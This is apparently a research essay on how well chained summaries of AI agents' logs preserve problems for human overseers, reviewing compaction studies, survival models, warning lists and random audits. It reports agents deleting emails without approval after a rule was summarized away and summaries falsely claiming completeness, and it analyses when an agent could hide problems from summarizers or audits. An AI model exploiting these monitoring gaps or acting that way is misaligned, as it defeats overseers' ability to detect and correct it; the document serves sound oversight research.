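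A fixed survival rate for conclusions describes this poorly, because whether a conclusion survives one level depends on what earlier levels did to its qualifications. Problems in logs can depend on context in the same way. Deleting a test is alarming if the test was failing but routine if it was a duplicate, so if one summarizer drops the word "failing", the next is more likely to omit the deletion.

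Keyphrases that had survived so far became more likely to survive the next level, as the mixture model predicts, but facts became less likely to, even though a B was enough to count as survival. Neither trend fits a constant survival rate. Crowding probably explains much of the decline for facts, since a 1,000-character summary has padding to cut and a 125-character summary has room for only one or two facts. Distortion adds to the decline, because a summary can keep the words "coffee" and "mortality" but reverse the relation between them. An operator who checks a pyramid by searching for words such as "deleted" and "test" would therefore overestimate how many problems survive.

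Chains kept more facts when the intermediate summary was good. For each abstract and length, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked the summary with the most A grades out of the eight and examined the summaries that the next workers wrote from it. These successors kept most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did, except for conclusions and the general description of the treatment. Successors of the worst summaries did badly. A level's miss rate therefore depends on the quality of the summaries from the level below, which the model with one fixed rate per level leaves out. An operator can't easily copy the method, though, because picking the best summary required a list of the facts in the original.

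Workers who did well on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers when they summarized the abstract directly, but not when they worked in a chain. This is an argument for using the strongest summarizers at the first level of a pyramid, although that level also needs the most summarizers. Among chain summaries of similar quality, those that kept more of the abstract's own phrases lost less at the next step.

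The workers were mostly laypeople summarizing technical prose, and each step halved the text, whereas each level in the running example cuts it to about a tenth. So the directions of these effects are more likely than their sizes to carry over to language models.

### Drift between neighbors and loss from the source

Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, compared chains of summaries written by people and by language models. Their dataset, TransTrace, contains 700 chains starting from more than 200 paragraphs of news, law, medicine and science. In some chains, five people took turns writing a summary of 50 to 60 words, each after the first working from the previous person's summary. In others, a language model wrote all five summaries. Mixed chains had only two steps, one by a person and one by the model Llama 3 8B. The fixed length is a strength of the design because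 losses after the first step can't come from a shrinking word limit.

The researchers propose three metrics, each an average over the steps of a chain.

| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Information Degradation Rate | Difference in meaning between each text and the one before it | A fact lost at the first step counts once, however long it stays missing |
| Meaning Preservation Entropy | Uncertainty about whether each fact survived, −p log p | A fact that has certainly gone scores as well as one that has certainly survived |
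| Cascaded Hallucination Propagation Index | Chance that the source does not support the summary | A summary can be accurate and still omit any number of facts |

The first metric averages the drift between neighboring texts in a chain, so it doesn't measure the total loss from the source. Suppose the first summary has a similarity of 0.6 to the source, and the next four copy it word for word. The average drift is 0.4/5 = 0.08, although everything the first summarizer left out is still missing at the end. Another chain might reword every sentence at every step and keep every fact. With a similarity of 0.85 between neighbors, its average drift would be 0.15, nearly twice as high.

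The published results contain a similar reversal. Chains by the model Mistral-Saba had the lowest drift, at 0.11, and scored 0.70 for how well the source supported the summaries. Chains by the system Compound Beta drifted more, at 0.21, but had the highest support of any single-model chain, at 0.82.

Among the five-step chains, those written by people did worst on both measures, with a drift of 0.24 and support of 0.46. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that chains of models drift the most. Mixed chains drifted about as much per step as human ones, at 0.23 to 0.25. Their support was much higher, at 0.80 to 0.82, but they also had three fewer steps in which to go wrong. The support score and the third metric add up to almost exactly 1 for every system, so they amount to one measurement. The results show that repetition by people did more harm than repetition by these models. However,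 none of the metrics is a miss rate, and Acharjee and colleagues report averages over whole chains, not survival at each step, so their results can't distinguish constant survival rates from a mixture.

### Telling extra passes from lost space

Holding the final length fixed is another way to isolate the effect of earlier passes. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries of phone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. The model worked either from human transcripts and translations or from the output of a speech recognition model and a translation model. Summaries based on the automatic output covered little more than half as many of the important facts as those based on the human versions. Yet more than 90% of what they stated was still accurate, so an operator who measured only accuracy would hardly have noticed the loss. Accuracy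 stayed high because GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries when its input contained errors.

Repeated translation can damage a text even though translation doesn't require shortening it. In one example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a news article picked up distortions as the model Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back several times.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, makes AI agents lose track of their users' rules. Part of the evidence is that agents solved as many programming tasks when software replaced old tool outputs with placeholders as when a model summarized them. But solving the task is a weak test of whether an agent retained the rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that summaries can drop rules without changing an agent's benchmark score, because the score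 measures whether the agent finished the task and the rules concern how it should work. In a set of 269 rules from coding sessions, those about process and scope disappeared most often.

A cleaner test would vary the number of levels and keep the length of the top summary the same. Current models can meet a length target closely enough for this. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which compares how well models condense agents' records, sets a target of 10% of the original length and lets a model try again if it misses. Of 2,400 summaries, 87% were between 9.7% and 10.3% of the original length.

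Results at one summary length may not hold at another, especially for a running summary that takes in new evidence at every step. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models a chain in which each learner makes one observation and passes its beliefs on through a channel of limited capacity. When the channel carried fewer than about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first. Above 10 bits, the chain learned almost as well as it would have with perfect communication. If running summaries have a similar threshold, shortening them modestly could make a chain lose evidence instead of accumulating it.

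### Planted facts and rules

The most direct test is to plant known facts and check whether they appear in later summaries. Recent experiments do this with *compaction*, the summarizing that AI agents do when they run out of context.

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten invented facts, including a rollback deadline and a code for a build freeze. The agent then audited source files under a memory limit that forced 108 compactions. The first summary contained none of these facts. After 29 summaries, a search by the agent happened to bring them back into its record, and the next two summaries included all ten, but the one after that included none.

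In a second run, software put the facts back into the record after every compaction, so nearly every summarizer had a chance to keep them. Of the 138 summaries in that run, 53 contained all ten facts and 85 contained none. None of the 246 summaries in the two runs contained only some of the facts. If each fact had survived independently in 38% of the second run's summaries, fewer than one summary in 100 would have contained all ten facts or none.

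This fits the shared-fate model almost exactly, so ten planted facts were no more likely to produce at least one warning than a single fact would have been. But the facts arrived together in one block, and the survival of problems from ten separate logs would probably be less closely correlated.

The survival rate also changed during the second run, although the facts and the model stayed the same. None of the first three summaries kept the facts, 53 of the next 63 did, and none of the last 72 did. A miss rate measured in the middle of the run would have badly underestimated the miss rate at the end. But Saha completed only one run of each kind, with a small model, so other runs could differ.

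Some summaries were also confidently wrong. In a pilot, one summary included a statement that the agent had kept all ten facts, but it contained none of them. In the second run, the agent came to believe there was a "Phase 52" covering files 203 to 206, although the audit had only 16 phases and 64 files, and the mistake carried over into later summaries. A statement in the top summary that nothing is missing is therefore weak evidence that the summary is complete.

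In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a small model read a long document in pieces and repeatedly summarized its memory. It recalled between 33% and 56% of twelve planted facts, and did worst when it summarized most often. *Facts as First Class Objects* tested a single pass, in which Claude condensed 2,000 facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their length. Asked about 20 of them, the model answered 8 correctly, said that it no longer had the other 12 and got none wrong. This fits the Z-channel pattern, in which facts are omitted but not invented. With only 20 questions, however, the true recall could be from about 19% to 64%, and the rate of wrong answers could be more than 10%.

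Both tests probably overstate how much of the original information an overseer would get from a summary, because a question about a particular drug tells the reader what to look for, while an overseer has to notice a problem without such a cue.

Users' rules are closer to what an overseer needs, since an act is often a problem only because a rule forbids it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test suite called ConPACT, in which compaction kept an average of 17% of users' rules. Four levels of such compaction would keep 0.08% of the rules if every rule had the same independent chance of surviving each level, but the full 17% if summarizers always recognized the same rules. Measuring one level therefore leaves a 200-fold range for the share of rules that survives all four.

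*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that repeating a rule helped only to a limited extent, and that the first few repetitions brought most of the benefit. This is consistent with summarizers tending to keep or drop all the copies together.

The same study shows that an agent's compliance with a rule is poor evidence that the rule survived compression. One compression method kept 17.5% of 126 rules written by people who had reported software issues, yet agents complied in 82% of cases, compared with an upper bound of 96%. This is presumably because agents follow many rules by default.

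Distortion can also lead a later reader to mistake a restriction for permission. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "authority collapse", in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits its source put on using it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory systems and models.

### Fitting the models to survival data

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) has the longest series of measurements of how many facts survive. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent had to share the important parts with the next one. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 facts and ran the chain 100 times. On average, about 9 facts remained after 20 passes and 8.8 after 100.

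The multiplicative law can't fit both numbers:

1. The surviving shares are 9/26 = 34.6% after 20 passes and 8.8/26 = 33.8% after 100.
2. Fitting sᴸ to the earlier share gives s = 0.346^(1/20) = 0.948.
3. At that rate, 0.346⁵ = 0.5% of the facts would remain after 100 passes, or about 0.1 facts instead of 8.8.
4. Fitting the later share instead gives s = 0.338^(1/100) = 0.989, which predicts about 21 facts after 20 passes instead of 9.

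A mixture model fits better. It assumes that a share c of the facts never disappears and the rest survive each pass with probability s, so the share surviving after L passes is c + (1 − c)sᴸ. If c is 33.8%, the other facts must contribute the remaining 0.8 percentage points at the 20th pass, which requires s²⁰ = 0.012, or s = 0.80. The fit is exact, but a model with two unknowns can nearly always match two numbers.

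The survival of individual facts doesn't fit the simple mixture. If some facts were permanent and the rest perishable, each would reach the end of nearly every chain or almost none. The city's name survived in every chain, but the mention of the City Council survived in half and the 6–3 vote in 30%. Giving each fact its own constant survival rate doesn't fit the data either. Those two facts alone would then have lowered the average number of surviving facts by about 0.9 between the 20th and 100th passes, but the average for all 26 fell by only about 0.2.

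A better explanation is that once the text had shrunk from 195 words to about 50, the agents had little left to cut and passed it on almost intact. Which facts remained by then depended partly on chance in the early passes. A pyramid would benefit much less from this stability, because each level merges ten texts and has to cut again.

The statements that most resembled warnings also disappeared fastest in the early passes. One example from the article is a councilman's objection that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget likely to grow. Claims and hedges like these had a half-life of one pass, meaning that half were gone after one agent had relayed the text. If that rate held, only 6% would survive four passes. Percentages, quotes and durations had half-lives of up to three passes, and with a half-life of three, 40% would survive four passes.

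The 100 repetitions make these averages precise for this article, but they all use the same 26 facts. If those were a random sample of facts from news articles, the share of such facts that lasts could be from about 19% to 54%.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) has a series with more points, from 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working as an agent. Min and Chen tracked decisions and to-do items from one summary to the next. The table covers entries that had support in the agent's record. Here the single rate comes from the first row and the two mixtures from the first two rows, so the last two rows test the mixtures.

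| Summaries later | Still present | Single rate | Beta-distributed rates | Short-lived and lasting entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 5.1% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 1.2% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 0.3% | 9.1% | 5.8% |

For the beta distribution, the first two rows require a/(a + b) = 0.226 and (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) = 14.4/22.6 = 0.637, which gives a = 0.20 and b = 0.68. In the last column, 65% of entries disappear in the first summary, and the other 35% survive each new summary with probability 0.637.

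The single rate clearly doesn't fit the data. The mixture of short-lived and lasting entries fits better than the beta mixture, because the chance of surviving the next summary levels off at around two-thirds, while the beta distribution predicts that it keeps rising. But the data can't settle the choice between the two mixtures, because at most 90 of the runs were long enough to contribute to the last row, and entries from the same run may be kept or lost together. The percentages also aren't miss rates, since the model could rightly remove finished tasks and the matching could overlook reworded entries.

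Min and Chen also found that each summary contained about four decisions or to-do items with no support in the record, whether it came early or late in a run. Only a fifth of these carried over to the next summary, so the model was writing new ones each time. This matches the assumption that new inventions can enter at every level. Unsupported entries were correct 91% of the time, compared with 92% for supported ones, so most would not be false alarms. Those that were wrong could still do harm. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent's fatal action followed an entry in a summary, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by the record.

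An operator could settle the question for a particular pyramid by staging problems and following each one to the top. If the average miss rate is known to be 10% per level, the multiplicative law predicts that 66% of the problems will get through four levels, and the beta distribution from the earlier example predicts 81%. About 70 staged problems would give an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance level. Each problem needs its own run, because problems in the same run may be kept or lost together, as Saha's facts were. The reader at the top should also be asked an open question, such as whether anything needs action, because a question about a deleted test would give the answer away.

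## Re-reading the source, audits and lists of warnings

Besides improving the summarizers, an operator whose pyramid loses too many problems can let warnings bypass the upper levels, have a higher level read the logs again, or send people to check logs directly. The table shows the effect of each remedy when four levels each miss 10% of problems independently, assuming that a person who opens a log recognizes any problem in it.

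| Remedy | Chance of detecting a problem in one log | Result | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s⁴ | 65.6% | None |
| Software copies first-level warnings to the top | s | 90% | More false alarms |
| Third-level summarizers read the logs again | s² | 81% | 10,000 logs |
| People open every log named in a warning | s⁴ | 65.6% | One log per warning |
| People read a random fraction q = 5% of the logs | 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s⁴) | 67.3% | 500 logs |

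### Copying warnings upward

Suppose each first-level summarizer writes a list of warnings alongside its summary, citing the log number for each warning. Ordinary software then joins the lists and passes them to the top without rewording them, so a problem reaches the top as long as its first-level summarizer lists it. To deliver 90% of the problems, the first level can miss 10% of them, whereas in a four-level pyramid without these lists, each level can miss only 2.6% of the problems that reach it. Software should do the copying because a language model that dropped 1% of the entries at each of the upper three levels would reduce detection from 90% to 87%.

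The gain is smaller when the same problems are hard at every level. With the beta-distributed survival rates from the earlier example, the list raises detection from 81% to 90%. It adds nothing if every level misses the same problems.

False alarms accumulate because no level removes them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and every level able to add a warning about any log, the list collects about 40 false alarms. An ordinary pyramid would deliver 34, since it loses a few by accident. With the nine real warnings included, the list would take up about 930 tokens, nearly five times OpenAI's limit for a summary, so it needs its own space. The list also grows in proportion to the source, so for 100,000 logs with the same rates, the overseer would receive about 490 warnings and need 20 hours to check them.

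A test in *Facts as First Class Objects* suggests how much the upper levels can lose. It placed 20 unusual project rules, such as a ban on a popular caching tool, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the rules remained, compared with 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. Copying the rules unchanged from the first summary would have kept the share at 91%. The losses were also worse than the multiplicative law predicts. Based on the first round, 75% of the rules should have remained after three.

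*Lost in Context Compaction* tested a separate list of users' rules, which a dedicated extractor collected and appended to the summary. This method kept over 90% of the rules in all three test scenarios, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. In the hardest scenario, long chat histories, a summarizer specifically told to preserve the rules still kept less than 40%, so a separate pass seems to matter more than the instruction. The tests covered only one round of summarizing, so they don't show how much a list would help over several levels.

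A reader who receives a rule or a warning may still not act on it. In the same study, a user told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before its context was summarized, and in 30 afterward. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those 30. When the rule was restated, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

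### Mistakes that stay on the list

In *ConCise*, each round of document search uses only the question, the append-only list of earlier conclusions and newly found documents. The case for never rewriting that list depends on later searches not finding the same facts again. If they did, facts lost in a rewrite could be added back to the summary.

The experiments covered 12 combinations of three models, two question sets and two search methods. By the fourth round, the list had cut the input by an average of 65% compared with keeping all the earlier documents and reasoning. Accuracy rose in five combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one. With GPT-5, it fell in three of the four combinations. A list can therefore substitute for the full history while using much less input, but the experiments didn't compare it with a rewritten summary.

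The list also preserves mistakes. One question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. In the first round, the model wrote that it could not determine the answer, and it repeated this in the next two rounds despite new evidence. Its final answer was wrong, but it answered correctly when given the full history.

Outdated entries can do similar damage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which append-only memories performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up. In a list of warnings, an entry about a deleted test would become outdated if the agent's later log showed that it had restored the test. The safest way to record this is to add a second entry that cites the later log and keep the original warning. If a summarizer could delete the warning, a false claim that the test was back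 would be enough to hide the problem.

### Merging with source passages

Higher-level summarizers that reread the logs can recover what the summaries lost, but rereading all the logs takes as much work as the first level did. In the running example, each of the ten third-level summarizers would have to read 1,000 logs, or 600,000 tokens, and would probably miss more than 10% of the problems in so much text.

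A less demanding method is to send selected passages of the source upward with the summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this on 151 US court cases and 194 novels, each over 100,000 tokens long. In one version, the passages accompanied the summaries as supporting evidence, and in another they replaced the summaries. An extraction model chose the passages, or a search engine retrieved them using the summary as its query. A third way of choosing passages, based on citations, usually did worse. The table gives PRISMA scores for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models. PRISMA compares a summary's facts with those in an expert's summary and is scored out of 100.

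| Input to each merge | Court cases | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted passages | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Extracted passages only | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieved passages only | 43.8 | 25.4 |

Adding the passages to the summaries helped slightly, but replacing the summaries with passages did considerable harm. A passage often covered only one event, or minor details such as casual dialogue, while a summary of the same length covered several events.

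Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel against the book. When the inputs were summaries and extracted passages, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for summaries alone and 48.8% for passages alone. The first two percentages could come from summaries with only 22 claims each, in which case the difference would be three claims. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that assigns one agent to each document and merges their findings, has since adopted the method.

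In this method, each level above the first chooses its passages from those the level below sent up, so it doesn't fully return to the source. If both the first-level summary and its passages omit a deleted test, no higher level can find it. The passages do give each problem a second way to reach the top. If they preserved half of the problems that the summaries dropped, the miss rate per level would fall from 10% to 5%, and 81% of problems would reach the top. Retrieved passages are unlikely to do that well, since a search based on the summary mostly finds text about what the summary already mentions.

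Keeping the whole source available works much better when someone knows what to ask. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, the small model recalled 33% to 56% of the planted facts from its summaries, but about 95% when it could look up the original text, however often it had summarized its memory. But an overseer who has never heard of the deleted test has no reason to look it up.

*LongSumEval* (2026) addresses this by drawing questions from the source and having a model revise the summary to include any missing answers. This requires another pass over the source, and the model that writes the questions may overlook the same problems as the summarizer. If the questions recovered half of the first level's omissions, detection would rise only from 65.6% to 69%, because the three levels above would still lose problems. With a copied list of warnings, the same step would raise detection from 90%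 to 95%.

### Following a warning to its log

An overseer who opens the log behind a warning can reject false alarms and correct distorted details. Checking the 49 warnings on the copied list would take about two hours. In ten hours, the overseer could open 240 logs, which would allow first-level summarizers to flag 2.3% of clean logs by mistake instead of 0.1%.

An omission leaves no claim in the summary for the overseer to check. Jama notes in *Fidelity in LLM Information Processing* that a fact-checker can compare an invented claim with the source, but "a missing fact triggers nothing." In the running example, the overseer could check every warning in the top summary and still detect only 65.6% of the problems.

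Distortions fall in between. Suppose that half of each level's 10% miss rate comes from distortion and that a distorted problem stays in the summaries as often as an accurately described one. Then 19% of all problems never reach the top, and 81% reach it in some form, including 16% of all problems that look harmless by then. To find that 16%, the overseer would have to open logs because of phrases such as "tidied up the payment tests", and most of those logs would contain no problem.

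An automatic checker can also make omissions worse. Min and Chen built one for agents' summaries that compares each entry with the agent's tool outputs and the previous summary, and deletes any for which it finds no support. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But the checker can't restore missing facts, and it kept only 64.2% of supported entries. In one task, it deleted a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients, and one of the two models then failed in two of three runs. If a checker kept the same share of supported warnings, detection with a copied list would fall from 90% to 58%. Labeling a warning as unconfirmed and leaving it on the list would be safer.

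### Random audits

A random audit can find omissions, because people choose logs without relying on the summaries. A problem then goes undetected only if the pyramid loses it and the audit also skips its log, which gives

detection = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − sᴸ)

Reading a sample of the logs helps very little when a problem appears in only one log. Reading 5% of them takes about 21 hours and raises detection from 65.6% to 67.3%, which means catching about one more problem in every six batches. To match the 90% detection that a copied list of warnings achieves, people would have to read 71% of the logs, which would take almost 300 hours.

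Audits work much better for a fault that appears in many logs.

| Logs that show the fault | Chance that a 5% audit includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The auditor also has to recognize the fault from the log. If the auditor had only a 20% chance of recognizing it in each affected log, the chance of catching it by reading 100 logs would fall from 99.4% to 63%. For weak traces such as suspiciously fast tests, auditors would need to compare counts across logs.

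Audits also provide a minimum level of detection that doesn't depend on the summarizers. If an agent disguised its problems well enough to fool every summarizer, the pyramid would detect none of them, but a 5% audit would still open one in 20 of the logs that contain them. This works only if the agent can't predict which logs people will read, the disguise doesn't fool those people too, and they audit every batch. The random samples in Anthropic's monitoring of computer use wouldn't meet the last condition, because reviewers open them only after a summary points to a violation.

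Choosing which logs to audit by risk can find more problems for the same effort. Suppose 10% of the logs, such as those in which agents changed tests, contain half of the problems. Spending all 500 audits on those 1,000 logs would raise overall detection to 74%. But agents could then hide problems in the other 9,000 logs without risk of an audit, so the operator should reserve some audits for those logs.

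### How many problems an estimate needs

Audits can also measure each level's miss rate for the problems that reach it. When auditors find a problem in a log, they check whether the top summary reports it. If it doesn't, they spend a few minutes reading the lower summaries that cover the same log to find which level omitted it.

However, real problems may be too rare for this to work quickly. A 5% audit of the running example has a 60% chance of including no problems. Even if 500 randomly chosen logs are all clean, the full batch of 10,000 could contain up to about 60 problems, at 95% confidence. The next table shows how many problems auditors have to find for a useful estimate. The last column assumes one problem per 1,000 logs.

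| What the operator wants to know, with 95% confidence | Problems needed | Logs to read |
|---|---|---|
| The pyramid's 34% loss, to within 10 points | 87 | 87,000 |
| The pyramid's 34% loss, to within 5 points | 347 | 347,000 |
| The first level's 10% miss rate, to within 5 points | 139 | 139,000 |
| That the first level misses under 10%, if it misses none of those found | 29 | 29,000 |

The first row alone would take about 3,600 hours of reading, or a 5% audit of 174 batches. It would take longer if problems from the same batch tend to be lost together.

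Staged problems give an estimate of the miss rate much sooner than random audits do, because the operator already knows where the problems are. But staged problems may be easier to recognize than real ones, so the two methods work best together, with random audits showing what real problems look like. Neither would correct for a kind of problem that the auditors overlook.

### Unannounced supervision in firms

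Economists have studied a different effect of random checks: people may behave better when a check could come at any time. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that control loss limits a firm's size, as Williamson argued, only under some forms of supervision.

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes their model, in which workers dislike effort and choose how much of the week to work. If a supervisor finds that someone worked only part of the week, that person is paid only for that part. Workers who aren't checked get full pay.

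If workers know when a supervisor is watching, they work only during those times. Keeping ten people working half the week then takes five weeks of supervisors' time. Someone has to watch the supervisors for just as long, and so on up to the owner, who would need five weeks every week. The owner's limited time therefore limits the size of the firm.

With unannounced checks, one supervisor can keep several people working. Suppose an owner can profitably supervise ten people this way. Each of them can supervise ten more, with the same wages and the same chance of a check, and so on at every rank. Since everyone faces the same incentives, effort doesn't fall with distance from the owner. Calvo and Wellisz prove that profit can then grow without limit if a firm with one layer of workers earns more than the owner could by working alone.

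The result assumes that workers care about their pay, that the firm can withhold it, and that supervisors report honestly and don't collude with the people they supervise. It also assumes that a worker's output doesn't have to pass through the supervisors. Qian's 1994 model drops this assumption by multiplying revenue by the effort of every rank, and if nobody works at full effort, the limit on size returns. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on subordinates. In a pyramid of summaries, it matters because a problem that one summarizer drops is lost to every level above. Unannounced audits might raise the survival rate s at each level, but only s⁴ of the problems would still get through four levels.

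Language models also have no wages to lose. An operator could create a similar incentive in training by comparing randomly chosen logs with their summaries and penalizing omissions. This might make a model more thorough, but the threat of a check can't help it report a problem it doesn't recognize.

Audits may do more to discourage the agents that write the logs from hiding problems. If an agent gains G by hiding a problem and loses K if the problem is detected, hiding it leaves the agent worse off on average when K times the chance of detection exceeds G. With the pyramid and a 5% audit together, K has to be only about 1.5 times G. If the agent can fool every summarizer, only the audit can detect the problem, and K has to be more than 20 times G.

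Collusion would weaken these incentives. Mookherjee describes a 1986 model by Tirole in which a worker bribes a supervisor to suppress evidence, and the owner has to reward the supervisor for disclosing it. In a later extension by Kofman and Lawarree, outside auditors cross-check the reports of internal auditors who may be colluding with workers. Similarly, in a pyramid, the randomly chosen logs could go to people, or to a model unrelated to either the agents or the summarizers.
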